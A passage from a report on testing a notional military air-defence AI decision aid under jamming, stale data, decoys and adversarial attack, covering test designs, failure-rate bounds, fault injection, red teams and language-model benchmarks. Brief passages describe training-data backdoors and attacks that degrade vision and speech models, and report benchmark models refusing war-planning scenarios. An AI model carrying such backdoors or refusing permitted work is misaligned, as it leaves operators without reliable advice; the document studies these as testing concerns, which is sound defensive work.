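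Still, much of the aid is ordinary software of the kind NIST studied, such as the code that drops a confidence score, replaces a timestamp or matches a report to a track. A three-way or four-way array is a sensible start for finding faults in that code, but its results are not strong evidence about the vision model or the recommender.

### Delays and the order of events

In *Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn and Kacker list timing among the issues testers must consider before relying on the rule. Another is the choice of levels, since an array can only combine the values the tester puts into it.

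A poor choice of levels can hide a failure. In the swapped identity described earlier, a late report attaches to an aircraft 2 kilometres behind a friendly jet. At a speed of 250 metres a second and with a matching radius of 1 kilometre, the swap needs a delay of between 4 and 12 seconds. The ten-condition plan uses delays of 1, 30 and 90 seconds, so none of its 59,049 combinations would reveal the fault.

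Engineers can choose better levels by basing them on the system's own limits, as the team did when it derived the 12-second rule for stale tracks. If they don't know of a limit, they need to test closely spaced values, because performance can drop suddenly between two levels, as it did in the frozen-frame tests of camera–lidar detectors.

The order of events needs separate treatment. Five events, such as a link outage, an IFF reply, a radar gap, a turn and a decoy launch, can occur in 120 orders. Running one sequence and then its exact reverse puts every event both before and after every other. Those two runs would catch a fault that appears whenever the radar gap follows the IFF reply, but they could miss one that appears only when the turn comes between the two. The team can use the loss scenarios from its hazard analysis to add sequences for such cases.

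### Factorial designs

Covering arrays expose failures but are poor at measuring how much each condition contributes to them. Factorial designs are better for that. A full factorial design includes every combination of the chosen settings, so the four-condition example would take 16 runs. The link is late in eight runs and on time in the other eight, and haze, missed replies and radar gaps are equally common in both halves. If three of the eight late-link runs fail and one of the others does, a late link raises the estimated failure rate by 25 percentage points, although the estimate is very rough with so few runs.

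The five-run array doesn't allow a fair comparison because the link is on time in only two runs, and one of those has no faults. A lower failure rate with an on-time link might just reflect the run without faults.

An array can sometimes identify the cause of a failure, though. If runs 4 and 5 fail every time and the rest pass, the late link and missed reply are the only pair that could explain both failures. With ten conditions, a failing run contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the team will usually need more tests to find the cause. It can repeat the failing run up to ten times, restoring a different condition to normal each time. If the failure disappears when the team restores the link, the late link was part of the cause.

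The Department of Defense requires its programmes to use scientific test and analysis techniques, which include designed experiments. Large factorial designs are expensive, so testers often run a balanced fraction of one. For ten three-level conditions, the smallest design in which every pair of settings appears equally often has 27 runs. It can estimate each condition's average effect only if the conditions hardly interact, and a tester looking for compound failures cannot assume that. Estimating all the two-way interactions as well takes at least 201 runs, one for each quantity estimated.

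Testers can get by with fewer runs if they use a covering array to find conditions that may contribute to failures, then run a factorial design on only those conditions. Three conditions at three levels each give 27 combinations, and repeating each combination ten times takes 270 runs. Testers can then check whether the conditions do more harm together than their separate effects would predict.

### Searching for failures

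Covering arrays and factorial designs fix the list of runs in advance, whereas an automated search chooses the next run based on the results so far.

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the disturbances in a simulation step by step. It might delay a message, block an IFF reply or make the jet turn. The program scores each sequence by whether it causes a failure and how probable the disturbances are, then tries variations on the best sequences. For example, one path to a wrong engagement might need a delayed link (probability 0.1), a missed reply (0.05) and a turn (0.2), for a combined probability of 0.001. Another path might need five disturbances with a combined probability of 0.00001. The first path scores higher, so the team sees the more plausible failures first.

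Those probabilities make sense for weather and worn-out transponders but much less sense for an enemy, who will jam the link at the worst moment if they can. One remedy is to penalise the search only for unlikely chance events and let it use any attack the red team considers feasible.

Boundary search instead looks for places where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the result. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to do this for uncrewed vehicles. In one of its simulations, moving an obstacle from 0.80 to 0.79 on the map's scale changed whether an underwater vehicle hit something or turned back safely.

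The method, which Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe, would work on the air-defence aid roughly as follows:

1. The team lists the conditions that can vary, such as the age of the friendly tracks and the gap between two aircraft, and decides how to score each run.
2. The tool runs some scattered simulations.
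3. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score for conditions it has not tried and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. It chooses new runs where the predicted score changes steeply or where it has little data.
5. It adds the results to the model and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.
6. It groups the runs by outcome and returns pairs that have nearly the same conditions but different outcomes.

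The last step is very useful for diagnosis. If the aid labels a jet correctly with an 11.9-second delay but wrongly with a 12.1-second delay, an engineer has a good idea of where to look for the cause.

Mullins and colleagues tested the search on mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. It found nearly all of the boundary in fewer than half as many runs as Latin hypercube sampling, a standard way of spreading runs evenly. However, going from two variables to three greatly increased the number of runs it needed, and the aid has ten. They also demonstrated RAPT on a simulated underwater vehicle, but they deliberately gave the vehicle simple decision software that would produce clear boundaries. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* reports that naval test facilities use RAPT to find the conditions that trigger faults in underwater vehicles.

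Random variation in test outcomes makes the search less effective. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, generated 40,000 scenarios for a vehicle with an imperfect navigation system, ran each one ten times, and found that the same scenario could succeed on one run and fail on the next. On artificial test problems with similar noise, a newer version of the search beat evenly spread runs when noise was low, but its advantage shrank as the noise grew and eventually disappeared. With severe navigation errors in the vehicle simulation, the tool's output was useless to a tester because it classified the whole test space as a boundary.

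To fix this, they looked at continuous measurements, such as the vehicle's distance from its target, as well as pass or fail. These gave stable boundaries even when the vehicle missed its target every time. For the air-defence aid, the team could record the fusion engine's probability that a track is hostile. A rise from 20 to 75 per cent is a warning even if the label changes only at 80. A language-model recommender may give different answers to the same input, so the search will probably work better on the fusion stage than on the recommendations.

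### Why a search does not give a failure rate

If a search finds 60 failures in 200 runs, the aid's failure rate in real missions could still be far below 30 per cent, because the search favours conditions likely to cause failures. All 60 failures may also come from the same fault. If the conditions where the search concentrated its runs occur in 0.5 per cent of real missions and half of those missions fail, they add only 0.25 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

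If all forty-five runs in a covering array pass, the team can't use them to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate in service, because the runs aren't a random sample of missions. That estimate requires runs drawn at random from a stated set of conditions.

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate, *p*, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate, *p*, is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would be expected to produce a failure. With no failures, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

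These limits are weak for a busy air campaign. A 1 per cent limit would allow 410 wrong engagements over the 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 Iraq invasion. Showing that the expected number was below one would take about 123,000 test runs without a wrong engagement.

The runs also have to be independent. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, 300 copies of one scenario amount to a single test. Runs with correlated results also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs come from ten simulated days, with 30 runs on each, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.2. Under the formula used earlier for agents with shared errors, each day's 30 runs are equivalent to about 4.4 independent runs, or about 44 in total. The upper limit then rises from 1 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent.

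Random missions are a poor way to test rare conditions. A condition present in 1 per cent of missions has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of never appearing in 100 random missions. Even when it appears, one or two runs give little evidence of how the aid handles it. Collecting 300 runs with that condition would take about 30,000 random missions, but a tester who sets it deliberately needs only 300.

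### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets the team run rare conditions more often than they occur, then correct for having done so. The team multiplies each result by a weight:

weight = probability in real missions ÷ probability in the test

For example, suppose jamming coincides with a broken transponder in 1 per cent of missions, and the team includes the two together in half of its 400 runs. Each of those 200 runs has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. Each of the others has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or 1.98. If 20 of the runs with both faults fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is

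(20 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) ÷ 400 = 0.001

That is 0.1 per cent. In 400 random missions, the two faults would have coincided about four times, and the team would probably have seen no failures.

The estimate is less certain than it looks, because a single failure among the ordinary runs would have added almost 0.5 percentage points, five times the estimate itself. Seeing no failures in 200 ordinary runs does not rule out a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent in those conditions. Importance sampling therefore works best when the team has good reason to think that nearly all failures occur in the conditions it has emphasised.

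The weights also depend on a forecast of wartime conditions. If jamming and a broken transponder coincide in 5 per cent of missions instead of 1 per cent, the estimate rises to 0.5 per cent even though the aid has not changed. It is safer to report the measured 10 per cent failure rate under those conditions alongside any overall figure, so that commanders can apply their own view of what the enemy will do.

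### Dividing a fixed budget

Now suppose the team can afford 1,000 simulated runs of the whole chain, which at ten minutes each take about a week. A script stands in for the watch officer. One reasonable division is:

| Purpose | Runs | How the team chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 183 | Four-way covering array |
| Order and timing | 67 | Sequences from the hazard analysis, some reversed |
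| Search | 300 | Boundary search around the most worrying results |
| Repetition | 300 | One dangerous combination, with random flight paths and timings |
| Reserve | 150 | Finding causes and checking repairs |

The team could run the 45-run, three-way array four times with about as many runs as the four-way array needs. This would test each three-way combination four times. The four-way array already tests each one at least three times, because it must pair each three-way combination with all three levels of every other condition. If a combination triggers a fault half the time, three tests have a one in eight chance of missing it, compared with one in 16 for four tests. Repeating the three-way array therefore has a small advantage in finding such faults, but the four-way array also covers every four-way combination at least once.

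The 300 search runs should vary only two or three conditions at a time, since RAPT's results suggest that searching over all ten would spread the runs too thinly. The 300 repetitions have to be new runs, because the runs that led the team to a dangerous combination are a biased sample of it. If all 300 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent, for that combination only. If the combination occurs in 1 per cent of missions, it would then cause at most about one failure in 10,000 missions. If six of the 300 fail, the estimated failure rate is 2 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 per cent.

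Spending all 1,000 runs on random missions would give a better estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, and seeing no failures would put its upper limit near 0.3 per cent. But two independent conditions that each occur in 1 per cent of missions would have about a 90 per cent chance of never occurring together in those runs. Using only random missions might suit a mature system with a long record of service under attack, but it would be a bad choice for a new aid whose dangerous combinations nobody has yet seen.

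The team can get more from its test budget by starting with simpler, faster tests. The Department of Defense advises testers to run large batches on individual AI components, drop conditions where the result is already obvious, and save the slower, more realistic runs for the rest. Its guidebook covers autonomous systems and excludes decision aids that take no physical action, but the same reasoning applies here. The team might run the fusion engine thousands of times overnight without the language model. If the full chain then gives different results, the Department says the usual cause is a flaw in the simpler model or its assumptions, which testers should fix before repeating the batch.

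The team should run the repetitions last. If it retrains the vision model or replaces the language model after 300 clean runs, the 1 per cent limit applies only to the old version, and the team has to start the count again.

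## Building degraded and hostile test conditions

A test plan may call for "strong jamming" or "friendly tracks 90 seconds old", but the team still has to decide what happens to each message and when. It makes sense to degrade the network first, then inject faults between the decision aid's stages, and add an opponent last, because a team that starts with all three will struggle to explain why a run failed.

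### Degrading the network

A network emulator is a device or program that sits on a link and delays, drops or slows the messages passing through it. It can also partition the network, splitting it into groups that cannot reach each other, and later reconnect them. The team should first vary these settings one at a time, because each causes different problems.

Testing with partial message loss can reveal a flaw that a complete outage would hide. Suppose 20 friendly aircraft are near the airfield, the neighbouring unit sends each one's position every 4 seconds, and the emulator drops half the messages at random. Messages still arrive on the feed without long gaps, but the last three reports on any given aircraft are all missing one time in eight. On average, two or three of the 20 aircraft therefore have positions more than 12 seconds old. The requirement that the team wrote after its hazard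 analysis measures the age of the newest message on the whole feed, so it would take effect in a complete outage but never in this test. The team needs to rewrite it to measure the age of each track.

When a link has too little bandwidth for its traffic, the delay grows over time. The neighbour sends five messages a second, so if the link can carry only four, a queue builds up. If the relay sends the oldest messages first, the delay reaches 7.5 seconds after half a minute and 30 seconds after two minutes, so a short test would miss most of the problem.

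The danger continues after the link returns, as in the failure path described earlier. After 90 seconds without a link, 450 messages are waiting. If the restored link carries ten messages a second while five new ones join the queue each second, the queue takes another 90 seconds to clear. For the first 78 of those seconds, every message delivered is more than 12 seconds old. The team should keep recording until the queue is empty.

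Settings can also interact. Suppose the link resends any message that the receiver does not acknowledge. With a delay of 3 seconds each way, the sender waits 6 seconds before trying again, so a message that is lost twice arrives after 15 seconds. With a delay of a tenth of a second, it would arrive after half a second. The delay and the losses together break the 12-second limit, but neither would alone.

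The timing of an outage matters too. A jet turning through 60 degrees at 3 degrees a second takes 20 seconds. In a ten-minute run, a 10-second outage that starts at a random moment has only about a 5 per cent chance of overlapping the turn. A better test triggers the outage when the turn starts.

### The emulator at Ivy Mass

The US Army used a jamming emulator at Ivy Mass, a 4th Infantry Division exercise in Colorado in April and May 2026. The division was testing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype that connects radios, computers, shared data and applications, some of which use AI. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes the emulator as a small, rugged device that fits in line with a vehicle's communications equipment. It imitates the effects of jamming without transmitting anything, so it does not disrupt civilian satellite or mobile networks. The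 risk of such disruption makes live jamming hard to arrange. So far the emulator covers low-orbit satellite links, 4G and 5G.

When a link failed, soldiers had to work out whether a cable had broken, their equipment had failed or an enemy was attacking, and then switch to a backup. The emulator team recorded which workarounds they tried and how well each one worked. It also reported network faults to the vendors and tested the repairs in its laboratories. According to Feeney, reports about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds. This increase shows that soldiers met and reported far more interference than usual, but it doesn't measure whether they got better at overcoming it.

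A device in a cable produces no signal for an antenna to pick up, so crews cannot use it to practise finding a jammer. Ivy Mass therefore also used live jamming. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* reports a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber red teams. Domestic restrictions ruled out actual GPS jamming, so other devices imitated it. The Army had never before combined jamming, space, GPS and cyber threats against NGC2 while units were on the move.

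The opposing force did especially well when it only partly jammed a link. Soldiers who knew they were under attack turned on their sensing equipment, but when the network just got worse, they tended to blame their own equipment and lost time trying to fix it. This is a good reason to test the air-defence aid under partial loss as thoroughly as under a full outage, since partial loss may not trigger the aid's rule about stale data and the officer may not notice it.

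### Injecting faults between stages

A network emulator cannot reach errors that arise between two programs on the same computer. For those, testers can put a small program at the interface between two stages. It logs each message, alters the ones that the plan specifies and passes them on. The team should first run it with no faults, to check that the program itself does not change the aid's output. It can then inject four basic faults:

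- **Stale tracks:** freeze one jet's position while the others keep updating. Use the original timestamp in one run and a current one in the next. The first run checks whether the fusion engine takes age into account, and the second checks whether it notices that the radar shows the jet somewhere else.
- **Missing identities:** delete the identity from a message, then replace it with "unknown", "no reply" and "not queried" in separate runs. An engine that treats all of these alike would count a jet that the IFF set never queried as one that failed to answer.
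- **Duplicated reports:** send one report by two paths. Then round the coordinates in one copy, as a relay might, because a filter that removes only exact copies will miss it.
- **Wrong clocks:** set the neighbour's clock 4 seconds slow. Fresh reports now look 4 seconds old, so the engine moves a jet flying at 250 metres a second a full kilometre too far forward.

The size of each fault should be realistic. A quartz clock that is off by ten parts per million gains or loses 36 milliseconds in an hour, which shifts the jet's calculated position by only 9 metres. A wrongly set clock is much more dangerous than one that has drifted.

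The test program should also use a single control for faults that share a cause. Suppose strong jamming blocks the IFF set 40 per cent of the time and the data link 40 per cent of the time. If the program triggers each fault independently, both fail in 16 per cent of runs. But if a real jammer always blocks both or neither, both should fail in 40 per cent of runs. A single "jammer" setting should therefore control both faults, and measurements from real equipment should determine how often they occur together.

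Fault injection can also stand in for attacks that are hard to reproduce. An enemy who tampers with training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model fail only when a certain trigger appears. The National Academies consider it intractable to test every possible trigger, and suggest making the model fail on purpose to check whether a monitoring system detects the failure. In the aid, testers could change "fighter" to "missile" on one track and check whether a valid IFF reply still prevents a recommendation to fire. This measures how well the rest of the chain handles the error, but not how likely the error is.

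### An opponent who adapts

An enemy will repeat the attacks that work best. Suppose the team has five attacks, four of which cause a wrong recommendation in 2 per cent of runs and the fifth in 30 per cent. If the team uses each equally often, the overall rate is 7.6 per cent. An enemy who discovers that the fifth works best will keep using it, and the rate will approach 30 per cent. If the designers then fix that weakness, the system will do very well against the team's five attacks, but the enemy will look for a sixth.

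A fixed list of tests can become misleading after a model is repaired, as a radar experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. Their model scored 57 per cent at finding and identifying vehicles in radar images. Simulated metal reflectors on the vehicles cut the score to 32 per cent, and retraining on images with reflectors raised it to 56 per cent. Repeating the same test would suggest that the problem was solved, because it would not include the larger or more numerous reflectors that Zhang and colleagues expected could hide a whole scene but did not test.

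To include an adaptive opponent, the test team can give a red team limited resources, such as one jammer and three decoys, and let it change its plan after each run. The red team should see only what an enemy could see, such as flights and radio signals, and not the officer's screen. The designers then fix the weaknesses it finds, and the red team attacks again. If the test team logs each red-team action, it can replay a failure later. It should also record the number of attempts before the first failure, because an aid that fails on the third attempt is easier to defeat than one that fails on the sixtieth.

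Testers can learn little from a red team's failure to break the aid unless the red team is skilled. The commander of the opposing force at Ivy Mass told Breaking Defense that his unit had only moderately more experience with electronic warfare than the soldiers it was jamming. The National Academies note that testers can check only for threats that red teams have uncovered, and that attacks on AI are evolving fast.

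### Which attacks are practical

Zhang and colleagues concluded in their RAND study that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies. Their experiments help explain why, and suggest that simpler methods often work better.

In one laboratory test, a simple image classifier was right 73 per cent of the time on clean images. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced that to 8 per cent. One who knew neither its design nor its training data reduced it to 18 per cent, so keeping the model secret gave little protection.

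Patterns that almost eliminated detection when added digitally to images were far less effective outdoors, when the researchers printed them, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Above about 100 feet, the printed patterns stopped working. Zhang and colleagues also calculated that even an attack that succeeded in 99 per cent of video frames would let the AI identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This estimate may be too optimistic because it treats frames as independent. Neighbouring frames look very similar, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

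Simple interference did more damage than an AI-specific attack in their tests of software that identifies speakers by voice:

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Attack designed for AI | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Some later evidence, including the multi-sensor attacks described earlier, suggests otherwise. Attacks on speech software have also improved. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer method that worked over the air in 70 to 100 per cent of tests without inside knowledge of the model, although researchers usually run such tests in quiet rooms. But the success of partial jamming at Ivy Mass fits RAND's view that an enemy may not need anything sophisticated.

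An air-defence unit must also contend with decoys, which RAND did not study. A sensible test opponent for the aid would therefore use most of its runs for jamming, delay, decoys and timing, and a few for attacks designed for the vision model. It would run more of those attacks if an enemy could plausibly obtain a copy of that model.

### Choosing where to run the tests

The team can create these conditions entirely in software, or connect the aid's real computers and radios to simulated inputs (hardware in the loop). It can also mix live forces with simulated ones, or run the whole test in the field. The ratings below are rough because much depends on the set-up.

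| Environment | Realism | Cost per run | Repeatability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only what the models include | Low | High | No physical risk |
| Hardware in the loop | Real equipment and processing delays, artificial surroundings | Medium | High, with small timing differences | Little risk |
| Mixed live and simulated | Real crews and some real aircraft, with simulated forces around them | High | Medium | Some risk from the live part |
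| Field exercise | Real weather, terrain and fatigue, but an imitation enemy | Very high | Low | Risk of accidents; limits on jamming |

A simulation can be more realistic than a field test. According to the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), testers commonly use simulation when a live test of the whole chain would be unsafe, infeasible or too expensive. For example, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that testers of the F-35 fighter used a simulator to create dense enemy defences that they could not reproduce in open air.

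Mixed tests are useful when the aid must handle more traffic than live forces can generate. At Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army experiment in the California desert in July 2026, a team of more than 100 people supplied simulated friendly and enemy forces. The team's leader, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, compared the simulated message traffic to a rheostat, a dial that testers can turn up as needed (Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*).

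To test the aid, the team might run thousands of simulations, repeat the 50 most worrying cases on real hardware, and take three or four of those to a test range. A failure that appears in simulation but not on the hardware is still worth investigating, because either the simulator is wrong or the hardware runs didn't reproduce the timing that triggers the failure.

### Validating the simulator

A simulator's results are useful only if it behaves enough like the real world for the question at hand. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires a "predict, live test, refine" cycle. For the aid, it could work like this:

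1. Testers state what they will use the simulator for, such as estimating how often the aid loses a friendly jet's identity under jamming. They also set the largest acceptable error.
2. They use the simulator to predict the results of a live trial.
3. They run the trial and compare the results with the prediction.
4. They correct the simulator and predict the results of a new trial. Reusing the first one would show only that they had fitted the simulator to its data.

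The operational test agency then accredits (formally accepts) the simulator for that use alone. Accreditation applies only to the conditions that the validation covered, so a simulator validated with clear radio links needs further work before testers can use it for tests with jamming.

A simulator can model each component accurately and still miss compound failures. Suppose it gives the IFF set and the data link the correct 5 per cent failure rates but treats the failures as independent. It will predict that both fail together in 0.25 per cent of encounters, whereas the jamming rates used earlier give about 1.6 per cent. A hundred ordinary live flights would produce one or two joint failures, too few to reveal the error reliably. A hundred flights with the jammer on would produce about 16, while the simulator would predict fewer than one. The team should therefore use its scarce live trials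 to test the combined conditions.

Errors that affect several parts of a simulator are especially easy to miss. If the terrain map leaves out a ridge, the simulated radar and data link will both work where the real ones would both fail. Many simulators run every component from one clock, so they never produce the mismatched timestamps that can occur between real components. And if the designers trained the vision model on images from the same simulator, it may do well in simulation by recognising quirks that real images lack. More runs will not expose these errors, because every run contains them.

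The Department of Defense warns that accredited models with different assumptions can give wrong results when testers combine them. For instance, one model might timestamp a message when the sensor takes the measurement, and another when the message arrives. Earlier guidance from DOT&E puts more weight on checking that the combined model represents the real system than on validating every component. Timm's team wanted to add a fuller model of jamming and other non-kinetic effects, but needed time to rule out unwanted interactions with its other models. It hoped to have the new model ready for the next experiment.

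The Pentagon's simulators have large gaps in representing these conditions. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for adding cyber and electromagnetic effects to the accredited simulations the department is building, and for improving simulations to represent successive attacks. It also reports that recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

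US missile defence shows how such gaps limit what testers can conclude. It links radars, satellites, command systems and interceptors in a chain much larger than the notional aid. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* reports that the programme still lacks an accredited model of Patriot, the missile system involved in the 2003 shootdowns. In the 2024 financial year, the Missile Defense Agency also stopped funding a simulation of the whole system, and DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. Flight tests do not make up for this, because the agency often designs them to demonstrate a new capability instead of recreating realistic combat.

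### What recent exercises tested

Exercises with AI decision aids also differ in whether they demonstrate a capability or test it under realistic stress. In November 2025 the US Air Force held Capstone 2025, a battle-management experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Participants used Maven and other Palantir software to revise missions and choose targets. The organisers made the task harder with more numerous and capable threats, bad weather, shortages of aircraft and weapons, and closed air bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*.

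These stresses occurred together, but they made planning harder without corrupting the information the software received. The account mentions no jamming, lost links or deception. The exercise exposed problems with how different services format and share data, and it enabled Maven to receive a standard type of military data-link message. These results are useful evidence that the parts can connect, but they give little indication of what happens when the connections fail.

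The Air Force's smaller DASH experiments, which compare teams with and without AI, have mostly produced figures on speed and quantity. In the second experiment, two vendors' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Each tool therefore produced about 300 solutions per problem, far more than an operator could check. An Air Force colonel said after the first experiment that machine errors were "on par with human error" (Breaking Defense). Similar error rates with good data do not show that people and machines would handle bad data equally well.

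Ivy Mass is the strongest public example of combined communications stress because soldiers faced jamming, cyberattacks and imitation GPS interference while carrying out a mission. It produced specific lessons about how units respond. But the published accounts do not report how often NGC2 showed a wrong position or identity, or whether its AI applications gave worse advice as the links deteriorated. They therefore provide more evidence about the network and the soldiers than about the chain from perception to recommendation.

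Project Convergence Capstone 6 followed in July, with about 10,000 soldiers and more than 90 technologies. The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" as the exercise ended, while the division's commander called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026)). Soldiers liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. They also reported overheating equipment, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that did not show them all the data they needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

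The heat was a common cause of failure that a test plan focused on enemy action could easily omit. Some soldiers got their antennas working again by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. To test the air-defence aid under similar conditions, a tester could heat its antennas and computers together while a jammer partly blocks the data link. The officer would then have to work out which problems came from the jamming and which from the heat.

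## Testing the recommendation stage when it uses language models or agents

A language-model recommender receives information about the airspace only through text that other stages write for it. In the notional air-defence aid, that text is the track list and the unit's rules for opening fire. If the list mislabels a returning jet as hostile, a recommender that ranks interception first has done its job correctly. It would pass tests that use accurate track lists, but those tests would not show how it handles a doubtful list.

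Suppose the recommender ranks the right option first for 98 per cent of accurate pictures but only 60 per cent of flawed ones. If 2 per cent of pictures are flawed on a quiet day, it is right about 97 per cent of the time. If jamming and decoys raise that share to 50 per cent, it is right 79 per cent of the time.

Some flaws are visible in the text, such as an old timestamp, an empty IFF field or conflicting readings from two sensors. Testers can fairly penalize the recommender for ignoring these. But no recommender could detect that a relay has replaced a timestamp, so that failure counts against the whole chain.

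Language models also seem to handle bad data less well than an obvious breakdown. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups by altering what their software tools returned. Depending on the fault, the agents passed an average of 86 to 100 per cent of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 42 to 52 per cent of those in which it returned poor-quality data.

### Missing and contradictory reports

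In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models plan battles when their information is incomplete or wrong. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models to write a course of action for each. A course of action could earn up to three points for its choice of targets, three for its allocation of forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. They converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

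In one set of runs, they deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the information, sentence by sentence. In another, they replaced the same shares of tactical facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored as follows:

| Information in the scenario | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
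| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

At the 40 per cent level, contradictory reports lowered the model's score by 0.36 points, while missing reports lowered it by only 0.10. If the same holds for the air-defence aid, a spoofed track would do more harm than a lost one, so testers should not use so many runs on link outages that too few remain for deception. The steep fall in score between 40 and 60 per cent missing reports is also a reason to test several levels.

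The models' plans got worse, but the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. When Li and colleagues removed details of terrain and civilians but left troop numbers, the models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, the models tended to follow one and ignore the other.

Li and colleagues also tested compressed models, but only three that were small enough to run on a laptop. Compression stores a model's internal numbers less precisely, which saves memory. Reducing the precision from 16 bits to 4 lowered Phi-3 Mini's decision quality from 0.22 to 0.12. Llama-3.2-3B complied with the law of war in 31 per cent of cases at 16 bits and in 7.5 per cent at 4 bits.

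The uncompressed small models took about 30 seconds per decision and almost never met a 5-second limit. The most compressed versions met it in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. Li and colleagues let each model finish before checking the time, so these results measure the models' speed but not how well they decide under time pressure.

### What WARBENCH leaves out

No reported run tested a model with missing and contradictory reports together, or a compressed model with either. In war, a single jammer could cause all three problems by blocking some reports, leaving the unit more exposed to false ones, and cutting it off from a large model in a distant data centre. The unit would then have to use a small local model, and the ones in WARBENCH scored only 0.17 to 0.22 even with complete information.

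The rubric gives no points for asking for more information or postponing a decision, so a cautious answer could score as badly as a reckless one. Some of the decline in scores is unavoidable, because even an expert could not earn full marks for choosing a priority target if the deleted sentence gave its location. Li and colleagues report no human scores on the same degraded scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the decline reflects poor reasoning.

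Three of the nine language models under test also graded the plans. When they used checklists written by military lawyers, their grades matched those of human experts in 85 to 93 per cent of 27 sample cases. But that check covered legal violations, which are easier to define than a good allocation of forces.

Li and colleagues ran the models in January and February 2026, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the scores are also poor estimates of what a current model would do. The test design is still useful, and a team could rerun the test with the recommender it plans to field.

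### Newer models and planning documents

In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, planning documents for ten invented crises. The documents included unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The models had to write mission analyses, which define the problem before anyone proposes a solution, and a grading model checked them against 1,257 requirements written by experts.

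The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across all the models tested under the main conditions, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in a single document, 49 per cent for points that required combining several facts, and 33 per cent for judgments the model had to infer. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, which an officer is unlikely to notice by reading the text because they leave no wrong sentence in it.

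The models also made about four mistakes per document, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In 44 per cent of cases, the section on known facts contained the mistake graders were looking for. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but ranked fifth for coverage, so testers should score omissions and false statements separately.

These results do not show how much the conflicting reports hurt performance, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not compare each crisis with a version without them. They also had no human-written analyses. Their grading model agreed with the majority of four military planners on 78 per cent of items, but on only 64 to 70 per cent of items about wrong moves, where the planners often disagreed with each other.

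Another benchmark, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026), used 519 prompts to test 21 commercial models' knowledge of the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. A recommender could answer every prompt correctly and still recommend firing on a friendly jet that the track list mislabels as hostile.

Testers need to check for refusals separately. In WARBENCH, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios. All three commercial models refused those linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from post-Soviet Eurasia. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's documents mid-sentence. If this happened during an attack, the watch officer would have no recommendation. Tests need to use realistic place names and the exact version of the model that the unit will receive, because a military version may have different filters.

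### When the recommender is a team of agents

Some recommenders are agents that choose their own sources and give tasks to other agents, known as subagents. The 240 test practices that Richard and colleagues reviewed came from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They found that these practices rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, and they argue that agents weaken all eight:

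| Assumption | How an agent might break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can group similar behaviour and sample each group | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which sensors to query |
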